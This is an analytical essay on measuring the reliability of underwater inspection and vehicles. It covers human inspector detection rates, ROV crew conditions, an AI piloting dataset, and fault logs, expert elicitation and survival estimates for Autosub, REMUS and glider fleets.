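### Does the inspector matter less than the weld?

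Many people who use detection curves don't understand them well, according to HSE's *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves*, a 2006 review meant to help its inspectors question safety cases. Users quote a curve measured on one thickness of steel for a whole range of thicknesses. They also apply curves for pipes to flat plates, and curves for single-sided welds to double-sided ones. By the same reasoning, a curve measured on ICON's tubular joints would be a poor guide to cracks in a ship's hull.

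HSE also warns against judging a method by the smallest flaw it has detected, because the largest flaw it has missed is usually much larger. In Brennan's table, inspectors found 72 cracks less than 1 mm deep but missed one deeper than 2 mm.

The review finds that human reliability usually matters less than other operational and physical factors. An earlier HSE trial, described by Bainbridge and McGrath (2001) in *Non-Destructive Testing*, offers a way to check this. Twenty qualified inspectors, with an average of 15 years' experience, searched steel test pieces on land with hand-held ultrasonic probes, all following much the same procedure. Sixteen of them inspected nearly all the pieces. The best three each found 14 of 20 defects, and the worst found 6. Together, the sixteen made 178 detections in 318 attempts, or 56 percent.

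So the choice of inspector could more than double the number of defects found. Detection rates varied even more between defects than between inspectors. Two defects were found by every inspector, and three others by only one inspector each. On a simple, straight weld in a pressure vessel, the inspectors made 59 detections in 60 attempts. They had much more trouble with thin walls and awkward joints, which send back confusing echoes. This fits HSE's view, although a range from 30 to 70 percent is too wide to ignore.

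The inspection method also mattered. Inspectors in the same trial who used magnetic particles failed to report a crack in only one of 72 attempts. Those attempts covered just five cracks, all smooth and open to the surface, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would find other kinds of crack.

Bainbridge and McGrath suggest several independent inspections to reduce random human errors. This would help catch a defect that half of all inspectors find, but it would do little for one that 19 out of 20 miss.

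A useful baseline therefore has to specify the method and joint type, and should include the spread among inspectors as well as the average. A robot that found 56 percent of the defects in the HSE trial would have done better than eight of the sixteen inspectors and worse than the other eight. Whether that is good enough depends on whom the asset owner would otherwise have hired, which the owner usually can't know in advance.

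A trial for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested work closer to that of an ROV inspector. Teams from commercial inspection companies used cameras to look for cracks, a method called remote visual testing. They decided whether each specimen contained a crack and, if so, estimated its location, orientation and length. The researchers then calculated the probabilities of detection and of false alarms for different scenarios. Researchers could run the same kind of trial with ROV inspectors and underwater video. The teams' results would probably differ, since another NRC trial, of methods for inspecting reactor welds, found "highly variable" performance in conditions easier than those in the field.

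### ROV crews at sea and on shore

In the SINTEF study for Norway's offshore regulator, Thieme and colleagues discuss at length what can go wrong when people inspect by ROV. But they give no rates for collisions, damaged cables or missed defects, and no figures for how long an inspection takes. Their discussion can help decide which conditions a future record should include.

Pilots have to judge where the vehicle is without the bodily sensations they would have on board. Their workload depends on visibility, the task, the equipment and their own skill. Delay in the video link also matters, and interviewees singled out variation in the delay as critical, presumably because pilots can learn to allow for a constant lag but not for a changing one.

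On simpler jobs, one of the pilots may also act as the inspector. Thieme and colleagues warn that this person may struggle to manage the cable during a complex operation. The cable can catch on an anode and trap the vehicle, and a pilot who is busy steering may overlook a detail on the screen. Combining the two roles can therefore lead to both snagged cables and missed cracks, so a count of either is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were on the job.

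Moving the crew ashore changes several of these conditions. Crews on ships typically work 12-hour shifts for two weeks, while crews on shore can work eight-hour shifts and sleep at home. Shore crews should therefore be less tired, but they hand over more often. They may also switch between several facilities in a short time and confuse one with another, especially if the drawings of an older facility are inaccurate. In some cases the video reaching an inspector on shore was so poor that the inspector had to analyse the recordings afterwards, when it was too late to ask the pilot for a closer look.

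SINTEF thinks that rested crews may collect better data if the link quality does not drop. This is plausible, but it is based on interviews and earlier research, and nobody in the study compared the defects found by crews on ships and on shore. So a miss rate measured on a ship might be too high or too low for the same people working on shore.

Some figures in the study measure only exposure, such as time underwater, not performance. Saipem reported that its Hydrone-R vehicle stayed underwater continuously for 167 days at the Njord field. That is useful, but calculating a rate of faults or missed defects also requires the number of each.

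Certification has a similar gap. ROV inspectors usually hold a five-year certificate that requires written and practical exams. Passing shows that an inspector met a minimum standard on the day, but an asset owner can't tell from it how many defects that person misses at sea.

A fully attentive inspector can still miss a defect that the inspection method can't reveal. Thieme and colleagues note that anodes often look intact on camera when they are nearly used up. A detector trained on labels from people who saw only the camera images would learn to pass the same anodes. Measuring these misses requires checking the anodes by another method.

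The study recommends research on how well different inspection methods reveal the true condition of the equipment, which could produce the missing detection rates. It also recommends a separate study of ROV pilots' experience, because few pilots took part in the interviews. That study would help explain why things go wrong, but it won't show how often they do unless the researchers also count events and hours.

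### Twenty hours of joystick commands

In October 2026, Wu, Dong and colleagues published a much more detailed record of piloting in *AQUAACT*. To train AI models to steer the vehicle, they recorded what pilots saw through the camera of a BlueROV2 Heavy and how the pilots moved the joystick in response. Experienced pilots provided 2.0 hours of usable recordings from Blue Grotto, a freshwater dive site in Florida, and 17.9 hours from a simulator that ran the vehicle's real control software.

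In the real recordings, the pilots mostly scanned a submerged deck or followed a diver. In the simulator they also circled a shipwreck, searched for oysters and followed a pipeline, among other tasks. The tasks most like commercial inspection, those involving pipelines and wind turbine foundations, account for less than two of the twenty hours.

To test the AI models, Wu and colleagues defined success exactly. In the pipeline task, the vehicle must see at least 75 percent of a set stretch and get within 5 metres of its far end. For most objects it scans, it must see at least 75 percent of each scored face and travel at least 270 degrees around the object in the right direction. A program scored each attempt from the vehicle's true position, and a person checked the result on video.

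Seven AI models made 50 attempts each in the simulator. The best model succeeded 10 times, and no model succeeded more than 6 times without a collision. All 70 attempts at the pipeline failed.

Wu and colleagues did not score the pilots in the same way. The models learned from the pilots, but the team cleaned the real recordings by hand and may have removed failed attempts, so the pilots may not have succeeded every time. The paper doesn't give the number of pilots, so a reader can't tell whether the recordings reflect a range of skill or one or two very good pilots. The 18 real deck scans last two minutes each on average, but that figure applies to one deck at one site.

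AQUAACT can't serve as a human baseline for inspection, because it counts a surface as seen once it is in view at close enough range, and none of the scored tasks requires finding a crack. It could become a baseline for steering if several pilots flew the same 50 starts as the AI models and every attempt were counted. Judging by the length of the existing recordings, this would take each pilot a little over two hours of flying. The results would still describe performance in a simulator, but they would compare pilots and AI models on the same tasks.

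Anyone applying collision counts from such a test to work at sea would need to be careful, because some checks there require the ROV to touch the steel. A record of real operations would have to separate intended contact from accidents and note whether each accident damaged the asset.

### Danger to the diver is a separate matter

Injury statistics for divers measure how dangerous the work is, not how well the divers inspect. A diver can miss a crack and still surface unharmed. Injuries are also counted per dive or per hour underwater, whereas calculating a miss rate requires knowing how many defects were present.

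Injury figures could badly mislead an asset owner if used as a substitute for records of missed cracks. They are easier to obtain, because an injured diver needs treatment and there is usually an accident report, while a missed crack may go unnoticed for years. Suppose that divers find 90 of 100 cracks and a robot finds 80. If the owner measures failure by injuries, the robot looks perfect because it injures no divers, even though it misses twice as many cracks.

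The owner may still prefer the robot because it keeps people out of the water. Missed cracks and avoided injuries should then be reported as separate figures, so that reviewers can see how much inspection quality the owner gave up. If an AUV replaces an ROV, the comparison should leave out diver injuries because the ROV was already working without a diver in the water.

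## Fault logs and the risk of loss for Autosub3 and REMUS-100

A few research groups have published mission-by-mission fault logs for their AUVs. The logs contain hundreds of faults and almost no losses. Operators need to know the chance of losing a vehicle before they send it under ice, so these groups had to estimate that chance from the faults.

An early example is the fault log of Autosub, a research AUV developed in Southampton. In *On the Reliability of the Autosub Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001) reviewed its first 240 missions, from dock trials in 1996 to science surveys in 2000. They found 64 faults in 2,994 kilometres. Human error was the most common cause. The faults rarely involved the vehicle's autonomy, and most might also have occurred on an ROV or a towed sonar.

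That finding applies to a simple kind of autonomy. Autosub followed scripts that engineers had written, and its software had only elementary reactions to problems they had foreseen. A vehicle that uses a trained network to identify what its sensors detect can fail in ways that Autosub could not.

The log also shows that comparisons of fault rates depend heavily on the unit of exposure. Autosub had 0.036 faults per mission in its first 55 missions, which were mostly short runs in a dock and a harbour, and 0.13 per mission in a later group of 37 long missions. But the later group had about one-twelfth as many faults per kilometre.

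Autosub came back from all 240 missions, but on the last one it hit an underwater cliff in the Strait of Sicily and was stuck under an overhang until an ROV recovered it. Such a rescue may be impossible under ice. The team counted seven missions, or 2.9 percent, on which they would have lost the vehicle if the sea had been covered by a rigid lid.

As a mission went on, the chance of a new fault in each further kilometre fell, but the chance of a fault that would have meant loss rose. The rise came from two of those seven missions, both long, on which the vehicle struck the seabed while following it. Without them, the chance of such a fault per kilometre was nearly constant.

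According to the model, the vehicle had a 64 percent chance of surviving ten missions in the Weddell Sea in 2001, with 275 kilometres under ice. It survived, although it hit the side of an iceberg at a depth of 150 metres.

### Five hundred faults and no loss

In 2009, Griffiths, Brito and colleagues, in *Reliability of Two REMUS-100 AUVs Based on Fault Log Analysis*, published the record of two commercial AUVs of a type first intended mainly for finding mines. California Polytechnic State University had used them for coastal research since 2001. The pair completed 189 missions and covered 4,031 kilometres without a loss. (The paper's abstract counts 186 missions.)

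The crews recorded 507 faults and incidents, one for every 1.28 hours or 8 kilometres. Yet 173 missions, or 91.5 percent, succeeded, and only 28 included an abort the operators had not ordered.

The 507 entries fall into 37 kinds. Seven kinds account for 92 percent of the entries according to the paper's text, or 89 percent according to the counts in its table. The most common, with 133 entries, is a failure to dive at the first attempt because of waves or the vehicle's buoyancy, after which the vehicle tries again with a porpoising motion. Another 115 entries record a tilt outside the normal limits, which happens when the vehicle senses that it is too close to the bottom, pitches up and stops its propeller. Many of the logged faults are therefore the vehicle responding to its surroundings as designed.

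A few entries are much more serious. A seal failed on one mission, and the vehicle filled with water and sank at the base of a pier. On another, someone had swapped two of the acoustic beacons that the vehicle navigated by, and it was heading for rocks when the crew rescued it.

A newer record for the same model is very different. HII (2026), the American company that makes REMUS vehicles, announced with the Australian Maritime College that the college's REMUS 100 had made 935 deployments in seven years. Equipment problems had caused only two days of downtime, and HII puts the vehicle's availability above 99.9 percent.

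The Australian vehicle may not have been more reliable than the Californian pair. A failed first dive causes no downtime, so a vehicle could have hundreds of them and still be available almost every day. The announcement doesn't give the number of faults, aborted missions, hours or kilometres, so nobody can compare the two records directly. HII also says that more than 90 percent of the 750-plus REMUS vehicles it has delivered are still in service, but not how many of the rest were lost rather than retired.

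### How far apart fault rates and loss rates can be

The US military has had enough drone accidents to measure both rates for aircraft. It counts a mishap when an aircraft is lost, a person dies or the damage exceeds $1 million. Griffiths and colleagues took the figures for three drones from a 2003 Defense Department study.

| Drone | Hours between faults | Mishaps per 100,000 hours | Faults per mishap |
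|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 32 | 32 | 98 |
| Pioneer | 9.1 | 334 | 33 |
| Hunter | 11.3 | 55 | 161 |

The Hunter had more faults per hour than the Predator, but each fault was less likely to end in a mishap. At the two aircraft's rates of mishaps per fault, the 507 REMUS faults would have led to between 3 and 15 mishaps, but the university lost neither vehicle. The ratio depends heavily on what the crew records. If they log every failed first dive as a fault, the number of faults per loss will be very high.

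Counting losses would avoid this problem, and glider users have lost enough vehicles to do so. But neither of the two REMUS vehicles had been lost, so a count could give only an upper limit on their loss rate. Griffiths and colleagues therefore asked experts how dangerous each fault had been.

### Asking experts about each fault

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists when there are too few data to calculate them. Much of the procedure comes from studies of nuclear reactor safety. The REMUS team invited six people with no ties to the university that ran the vehicles, and four completed the work. They had 4 to 15 years of experience with AUVs. The team sent them a worked example and reminded them that losing a REMUS-100 is rare.

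The experts judged how likely each kind of fault was to lead to the loss of the vehicle in four environments: open water, coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf (the floating edge of an ice sheet). For each combination of fault and environment, they gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought possible, a median and two quartiles. An expert thinks the true probability is equally likely to lie above or below the median, and the quartiles divide each half in the same way. Together, the five values show how unsure the expert is.

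With 37 kinds of fault, this came to 740 values per expert. Rating all 507 entries separately would have taken 10,140.

The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each set of five values. If several faults occurred on one mission, they combined the chances of loss:

P(loss) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

For example, two faults with 10 and 20 percent chances of causing a loss give a combined chance of 28 percent. The formula assumes that the faults are independent. Finally, the team sorted the experts into optimists and pessimists for each mission and environment, and averaged each group separately.

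The experts' estimates of the probability of loss often differed by a factor of a hundred or more. For the failed first dive in coastal water, their medians ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200. Over 133 occurrences, the chance of at least one loss would be 0.13 percent at the lower figure and 49 percent at the higher.

One expert estimated that each occurrence of any of the seven common faults had a 1 in 200 chance of causing the loss of the vehicle. At that rate, the 452 listed occurrences would have had a 90 percent chance of causing at least one loss. Neither vehicle was lost, so the estimate was probably too high.

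Individual experts were not always consistent either. For an incident in which a vehicle drifted under a raft of kelp for four hours without contact, one expert put the chance of loss at 80 percent in the questionnaire but 50 percent in the written comment. The same expert had given the lowest figures for most of the common faults.

### From judgments to a survival curve

The team then estimated how the chance of survival changes with the length of a mission. They adapted the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive. In the usual version, each case ends either in a death or with the patient still alive when observation stops. The extended version allows a fault to count as a fraction of a death:

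S(r) = product of (nᵢ − pᵢ) / nᵢ over all faults at distances rᵢ below r

S(r) is the estimated chance that the vehicle survives to distance r. For each fault, nᵢ is the number of missions that reached that distance, and pᵢ is the experts' probability that the fault would lead to loss.

Suppose a log contains ten missions and two faults. The first fault occurs at 5 kilometres, when all ten missions are still under way, and the experts give it a 20 percent chance of causing loss. The estimated chance of surviving past that point is (10 − 0.2)/10, or 0.98. The second fault occurs at 20 kilometres, on one of the six missions that got that far, and the experts give it a 30 percent chance of causing loss. The factor for this fault is (6 − 0.3)/6, or 0.95. The estimated chance of surviving beyond 20 kilometres is then 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93 percent.

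The answer would have been 75 percent if both faults had been certain to be fatal, and 100 percent if both had been harmless. The experts' judgments therefore largely determine the result, especially at long distances, where few missions remain and each fault has a larger effect.

For a typical 14-kilometre mission in coastal water, the optimists' judgments gave a 0.3 percent chance of loss and the pessimists' gave 1.9 percent. At those rates, the chance of having lost the vehicle reaches 50 percent after 232 missions (3,248 kilometres) and 36 missions (504 kilometres), respectively. The paper calls these distances the mean distance to loss, but they are medians. The means would be about 4,700 and 740 kilometres.

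The university's own record of 189 missions without a loss provides some check on these figures. The chance of such a record would have been less than 3 percent if every mission had carried a 1.9 percent risk of loss, and 57 percent if the risk had been 0.3 percent. Griffiths and colleagues also thought, based on this record, that the pessimistic estimate was probably too high.

For a 25-kilometre mission under sea ice, the two estimates of the risk of loss were 4.6 and 22 percent, and it is impossible to tell which is closer from a mostly coastal record. The two figures do not form a confidence interval, because the team sorted the experts by their answers, which made some gap between the groups inevitable. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the gap was large enough to make this way of combining judgments "of limited value". They planned to bring the experts together to agree on a single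 estimate for each fault.

### Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier

In February 2005, Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost Autosub2 beneath 250 metres of ice in Antarctica. The inquiry recommended a reliability analysis before future campaigns. In *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss*, Griffiths and Trembanis designed one for Autosub2's successor, Autosub3. They wanted outside experts to make the estimates because Griffiths had made the earlier ones himself and worked closely with the development team.

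The researchers looked for records of actual losses to help the experts judge realistically, but found few. One marine insurer had not paid for a lost AUV in two years. As far as the researchers knew, all of the roughly 150 vehicles made by Hydroid, then the manufacturer of REMUS, had survived. One had been missing for ten months before it turned up essentially intact, so a slightly earlier count would have included a loss.

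The number of faults and experts differs between reports. Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis (2008), in *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV*, used 63 faults and ten independent experts, eight of whom answered the main questionnaire. Brito and Griffiths, in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*, added three of the centre's own experts. They give the number of faults as 67 in one place and 69 in another. Their tables suggest this is because trials in 2008 added four faults to the original 63, and the Antarctic campaign added two more.

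Experts disagreed here too, partly because the log entries were short. One entry described a loose rudder and fin that the crew had found and fixed on deck before launch. Six experts put the chance of loss below 1 percent, but two assumed that nobody had noticed the problem in time. Brito and Chang (2018) later explained in *On the Reliability of Experts’ Assessments for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Risk* that, when assessing a failure of the vehicle's internal network near the coast, some experts pictured the vehicle grounding on a beach and others pictured it hitting rocks.

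The planned campaign would take Autosub3 beneath Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica in early 2009. The centre's director had to decide how much risk to accept, given the cost of the vehicle, its operation and its replacement. Brito and Griffiths set out the estimates for four possible programmes.

| Programme | Optimists' estimated risk of loss | Pessimists' estimated risk of loss | Risk the director accepted |
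|---|---|---|---|
| Six missions, no sea ice | 26% | 56% | 10% |
| Six missions, with sea ice | 40% | 81% | 17% |
| Nine missions, no sea ice | 53% | 86% | 20% |
| Nine missions, with sea ice | 64% | 96% | 23% |

The director had therefore set a numerical safety target without a human baseline. The target covered only the loss of the vehicle, and every estimate exceeded it.

The engineers redesigned a part that had failed on an earlier mission, and the analysts removed that mission's faults from the model. They also proposed watching the vehicle in open water before each dive under the ice. The optimists' survival curve for ice shelves fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 kilometres but by only 2 in the next 70. If F(x) is the chance of loss by distance x, then a vehicle that has survived to distance y has this chance of loss between y and x:

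(F(x) − F(y)) / (1 − F(y))

With F(30) = 0.10 and F(100) = 0.12, the risk over those 70 kilometres is about 2 percent. Sending the vehicle straight under the ice for the same distance would carry a risk of more than 10 percent. The benefit depends on being able to recover the vehicle if it fails in the first 30 kilometres.

The analysts calculated that Autosub3 would have to run 28 to 48 kilometres under observation, depending on which of the director's limits it had to meet. They assumed that it would first complete ten short missions without a fault.

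The calculated risk was within the limits only when based on the optimists' judgments. For the ice shelf, the optimists were two of the eight experts who had answered the main questionnaire. The director may have had good reasons to accept their view, but most of the experts judged the risk to be higher than 20 percent for a campaign that met a 20 percent limit this way.

There was no sea ice when the ship arrived, so the team began with the six-mission programme and planned to continue to the nine-mission one. On the fourth mission under the glacier, collision avoidance failed and Autosub3 hit the ice. It was damaged but returned to open water. The centre's experts judged that such a fault had a 58 percent chance of causing loss. After adding it to the model, they estimated a combined 9 percent risk of loss for two further missions. The director approved both, and the vehicle returned safely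 from each.

The 9 percent figure includes credit for 48 kilometres of observation, which is most likely too much for a fault of this kind. Open water has no ice shelf, so a 48-kilometre run there doesn't show whether a vehicle would avoid one.

### Did the predictions come true?

Autosub3's return from one campaign is only weak evidence about whether the optimists or the pessimists were right. The optimists had originally estimated a 47 percent chance that it would survive the nine-mission programme, and even the pessimists had estimated 14 percent.

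Brito and Chang tested predictions on a larger set of dives by Nereid-UI, an American vehicle that can explore under ice with or without an optical fibre link to a ship. Five experts assessed 113 possible failures in 2012, before the vehicle had any operating record. When combined in a fault tree, the optimists' median judgments gave a 55 percent chance of losing the vehicle during 20 hours under ice, and the pessimists' gave 91 percent. Brito and Chang assumed a constant failure rate and converted these to 18 and 45 percent for a five-hour mission.

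They then compared the predictions with 16 missions between 2014 and 2016. The optimists' figure implied 13 successes and the pessimists' 9. Six missions succeeded, according to slides by Brito and Chang. Only the difference from the optimists' prediction was statistically significant. Brito and Chang concluded that operators should use pessimistic estimates for early missions in extreme environments.

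But the experts had estimated the chance of losing the vehicle. Nereid-UI kept diving, so it must have been recovered after at least the first 15 missions, and the six successes must count something other than survival. Those 15 missions together lasted about 50 hours. Under the same constant-rate model, the vehicle's chance of surviving that long was 14 percent by the optimists' estimate and 0.3 percent by the pessimists'. Judged by survival, the optimists were closer, although both groups seem to have overestimated the risk. The comparison is rough because the estimates were for travel under ice and at least four of the missions were short tests of launch and recovery.

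The conclusion about whom to trust depends on whether an unsuccessful mission counts as a loss. Anyone checking a safety target against later missions could make the same mistake.

Experts also have to judge whether a repair will work, as the Autosub3 analysts did when they removed the faults of an earlier mission. Brito and Dawson, in *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments*, pointed out that nobody had studied how reliable these judgments are, and compared some with data from a later Arctic mission. Eliciting judgments is also slow, and the results apply only to the environments that the experts considered. Brito and Griffiths (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for predicting risk of autonomous underwater vehicle loss*, proposed adapting existing judgments to new conditions with a network of conditional probabilities, which would save time but still use opinions as starting values.

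### Mistakes that leave no entry in the log

All these estimates start from log entries, which record a failed self-test, an out-of-range reading, an aborted mission or a problem the crew noticed. A wrong classification by an ML detector may cause none of these, so the log can still show a successful mission.

The closest case in the REMUS log is the vehicle with the swapped beacons. Its software was working normally with the wrong positions, and the crew noticed the error only because they saw the vehicle approaching the rocks. Nobody is watching an AUV like this when it inspects a pipeline far below the surface.

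Some wrong classifications do have visible effects. If a vehicle fails to recognise a pipeline and hits it, the crew will probably record a collision, but to find the cause they would need the camera images and the detector's output from just before the impact. Without that data, they might blame a current or a faulty depth sensor, and engineers would repair the wrong part.

The survival calculation ignores unlogged errors, so it can make a vehicle with a poor detector look safe. It also leaves out missed defects, since they do not endanger the vehicle.

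Experts could still estimate how often a detector's mistake would lead to a collision. Suppose that tests on reviewed images show that a detector mislabels 1 pipe in 200, and experts think that 1 in 50 of those mistakes would bring the vehicle into contact with the pipe. The estimated rate is then one contact in 10,000 encounters. But if the experts disagree by a factor of a hundred, as they often did about REMUS faults, their answers might range from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500. The estimate would then be between one contact in 1,000 encounters and one in 100,000. To narrow that range, operators would have to record how close the vehicle came to each pipe, including on missions that seemed to go well.

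## Glider records kept by users and by developers

Two studies of similar gliders reached very different estimates of their reliability. The first used data from laboratories that had bought their gliders, and it gave a deep-diving glider about a 50 percent chance of completing a 90-day mission. The second came from the people who had designed their gliders, and it gave such a glider an 83 percent chance of going 100 days without a critical problem.

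### What the European laboratories reported

Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design*, pooled data from 205 missions that 12 European laboratories carried out with 56 gliders between 2008 and 2012. The gliders were Seagliders and two generations of Slocums, the G1 and G2. None of the laboratories had helped develop the gliders.

The laboratories filled in an online survey. For each mission they entered the type of glider, the length and depth of the mission, whether they recovered the vehicle and whether the mission ended in failure. If it did, they chose one of 15 primary causes, such as a leak, a dead battery or a collision with a fishing net.

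*Glider Operational Risk Management Programme* (Brito, Griffiths and Smeed, 2012) describes the original plan to collect data on every operational mission since January 2010. According to the published study, however, the team encouraged laboratories to send data "representative of a period of 2 years", so the laboratories seem to have had some choice about what to send. If they remembered failures better than uneventful missions, the gliders would look less reliable than they were. Two of the 12 laboratories supplied 119 of the 205 missions.

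The team counted a mission as aborted if a technical problem ended it before the planned recovery, and as a success if the pilots solved the problem and carried on. A mission that ended without a failure was "censored", so a glider recovered on schedule after 20 days, for example, counted as having survived 20 days and then dropped out of the calculation. The survey covered only whether a mission had ended in failure, so the team presumably also censored missions cut short by bad weather. They calculated survival with the Kaplan–Meier method, using actual failures instead of experts' probabilities.

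| | Deep gliders | Shallow gliders |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 128 | 77 |
| Days at sea | 4,793 | 960 |
| Aborted missions | 47 | 16 |
| Gliders lost | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of no abort | about 50% over 90 days | 59% over 30 days |
| Chance of no loss over 30 days | 97% | 90% |

The main paper's conclusions swap the 50 and 59 percent figures. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems* (2014), gives 59 percent as a shallow glider's chance of failing within 30 days, not of lasting that long. The table uses the figures from the main paper's abstract, which fit the data best. At a constant abort rate, 16 aborts in 960 days imply a 61 percent chance of lasting 30 days.

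The 90-day figure is less certain than it looks because at least about three-quarters of the deep missions ended sooner, either as planned or because of a failure. For deep gliders, the chance of an abort was highest in the first 15 days and almost constant after that. Watching a glider for longer before sending it somewhere dangerous would therefore help less than it did for Autosub3.

### The reply from the developers of Spray

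Daniel Rudnick, Russ Davis and Jeffrey Sherman develop and operate a glider called Spray at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. They wrote *Spray Underwater Glider Operations* (Rudnick, Davis and Sherman, 2016) in response to what they called the "rather grim analysis" of the European data. Their main statistics cover 297 missions since 2004 that lasted more than five days. These missions totaled 28,091 days at sea, nearly five times the European total. Trained colleagues at other institutions ran missions that made up 7 percent of the time.

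After each mission, the team gave the glider a status from 0 (normal) to 9 (lost). Statuses 1 to 3 meant sensor problems, and 4 meant that marine growth had severely affected the glider's flight. The team classed statuses 5 to 9 as critical, which covered external damage, mechanical, electrical and software problems, and losses. Problems occurred on 84 missions and were critical on 49 of them, including nine on which the glider was lost.

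Rudnick and colleagues then calculated a hazard rate, which is the rate of new problems among gliders that have not yet had one. For each period of the mission, they divided the number of first problems by the length of the period and by the number of gliders that had reached it without a problem. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the chance of reaching time t without a problem is

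S(t) = e^(−H(t))

The chance of avoiding a critical problem for 100 days (S) was 83 percent, with H at 0.18. When only losses and failures that left the glider uncontrollable were counted, S was 95 percent and H was 0.05. For missions since October 2011, S for critical problems was 87 percent.

Spray's developers attributed their better results mainly to experience. Because they had designed the glider, they understood its faults and could change the design as they found them. They replaced the batteries and checked each glider thoroughly between missions. They also thought that Spray might have advantages, such as an antenna in each wing, a backup transmitter in the tail and a vent to clear air from the hydraulic system. The European users, by contrast, had started in the "early, heady days of glider availability".

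The Scripps team also kept gliders on three survey lines off California for 97 percent of the intended time from 2009. This shows the whole operation worked well, but it is not a failure rate, because a team with less reliable gliders could achieve the same coverage if it had enough spares and a boat ready.

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

The two survival figures are based on different events. A broken sensor could count as the cause of an abort in the European study, but it was not a critical problem for Spray. A Spray glider could also continue its mission after a critical problem. In the longest mission in the record, one lost its tail fin, probably to fishing gear, and drifted as a float until a ship picked it up after 375 days.

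The Spray statistics also leave out 66 missions shorter than five days. Of these, 38 were deliberately short tests near home. The team ended most of the other 28 early at the first sign of trouble, and often repaired the glider and soon relaunched it. The European study had no minimum length, so missions cut short like this would count as aborts there.

By a rough calculation, these differences in definition probably account for less than half of the gap between the Spray and European figures. If critical problems occur at a constant rate, the 49 recorded in 28,091 days give Spray an 85 percent chance of lasting 90 days without one. If all 84 missions with any problem had ended early because of it, the chance would be 76 percent. Counting the 28 short missions as failures too would reduce it to about 70 percent. These assumptions are deliberately unfavorable to Spray, but the result is still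 well above the European figure of 50 percent.

Losses are easier to compare because both groups would count them in much the same way. The European laboratories lost 10 gliders in a combined 15.7 years at sea, or 0.63 per year at sea. Scripps and its colleagues lost nine in 77 years, or 0.12 per year, not counting at least one more lost on a mission shorter than five days.

Five of the ten European losses were Seagliders in Arctic or Antarctic waters, where rescue is unlikely. Leaving out those five losses but keeping the days at sea understates the European rate, yet it is still about two and a half times the Spray rate. With so few losses, however, a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in ten.

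### Design or experience?

Researchers can't use these data to separate the effect of the glider's design from the effect of its operators' skill. Nobody in the European study used a Spray, and everyone who operated one in the American study was a developer or closely connected to the developers. To do so, they would need records from ordinary buyers of Spray, or from the developers of Seaglider or Slocum.

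In the European data, abort rates did not differ significantly between the Seaglider and the deep Slocum G1, but the two makes tended to fail in different ways. Slocums had 14 of the 15 leaks. Brito and colleagues suggest that this is because users often opened Slocums themselves and disturbed the seals, whereas the makers generally serviced the Seagliders. If so, the leaks came from both design and handling.

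Seagliders had six battery and power failures, and Slocums had three. Per mission, which is how the study compares them, the Seaglider's rate was nearly eight times the Slocum's. But Seaglider missions were three times as long on average, so the rate per day at sea was only about 2.6 times as high. Adjusting for mission length widens the difference in leaks, for which the Slocum's rate was almost four times the Seaglider's per mission but 11 times per day.

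The companion paper describes individual cases in more detail. In 2012 a pilot changed the settings of a Seaglider near Antarctica to keep it away from sea ice. One new setting made it surface only after odd-numbered dives, and another allowed satellite calls only after even-numbered dives, when it was still underwater. Each setting was reasonable alone, but together they cut off communication, and the University of East Anglia lost the glider. A developer might have been less likely to make this mistake, but better software would have rejected the combination.

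Other failures had less to do with the user. A Slocum belonging to a Spanish laboratory lost contact near Mallorca in 2008 and turned up on a beach in Corsica almost four months later. The supplier concluded that an error in the hull's design had contributed to a leak that destroyed the communication systems.

Users can also misdiagnose faults. The researchers found that a fault someone had first diagnosed as a battery problem was really a leak caused by human error. The survey depended on users' own diagnoses, so its count of aborts is probably more reliable than its breakdown of causes.

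### Early models and difficult missions

Most of the European missions used the older Slocum G1. Deep G2 gliders had about a third fewer aborts per day than deep G1 gliders, but they flew only 14 missions, with five aborts in total, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Spray's loss rate fell over the years, with six of its nine losses coming in the first half of its total time at sea. The team was improving the glider and gaining experience at the same time, so these figures don't show which did more to reduce losses.

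Profiling floats show the effect of design more clearly. They drift with the current while moving up and down to take measurements. Only about 20 percent of one model, APEX, completed 100 cycles in 2000–01, compared with more than 90 percent by 2006. Users and the manufacturer had traced failures to the batteries and the buoyancy pump, and the manufacturer changed both. Users don't steer these floats, so most of the gain probably came from the hardware.

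Slocum gliders have changed too. According to Coogan, in *OOI Contributions Featured at 2025 Slocum Glider User's Conference & Sentinel Launch*, the US Ocean Observatories Initiative began operating in 2013 and had many problems with the gliders' steering fins in its early years. It worked with the manufacturer, Teledyne, to document the problems, and Teledyne then improved the fin.

A newer version can still be worse in some ways. The Initiative's first tests of the Slocum G3 suggested that it would last about 75 days on non-rechargeable lithium batteries, compared with about 90 for the G2. A 90-day survival rate would not have helped someone planning missions with the G3.

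Location seems to have made little difference to Spray's reliability. It had an 88 percent chance of going 100 days without a critical problem off California and an 84 percent chance in the Solomon Sea, much further from the team's base. The European study did find fewer aborts on deeper missions, but it did not separate the effects of the environment, the glider's service history and the operator's procedures.

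Both groups reported on their own missions. Brito and colleagues call their data unbiased because the users had no part in developing the gliders. That removes one motive for leaving out failures, but the sample may still be incomplete. The Scripps team had an interest in showing that its glider worked, and it decided which problems were critical. But it included every mission run through its servers, so it was less likely to forget the uneventful ones.

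### Newer fleets report days at sea but not failures

Far more data should exist now. *Progress in glider deployments in the last 20 years*, by deYoung, Caracciolo and Turpin, counts 3,009 deployments worldwide from 2004 to 2025, but most American deployments for 2024 are still missing from that total. *Progress and update in glider deployments in the last 20 years*, from OceanGliders, the international programme that tracks deployments, reports a current pace of about 350 missions a year.

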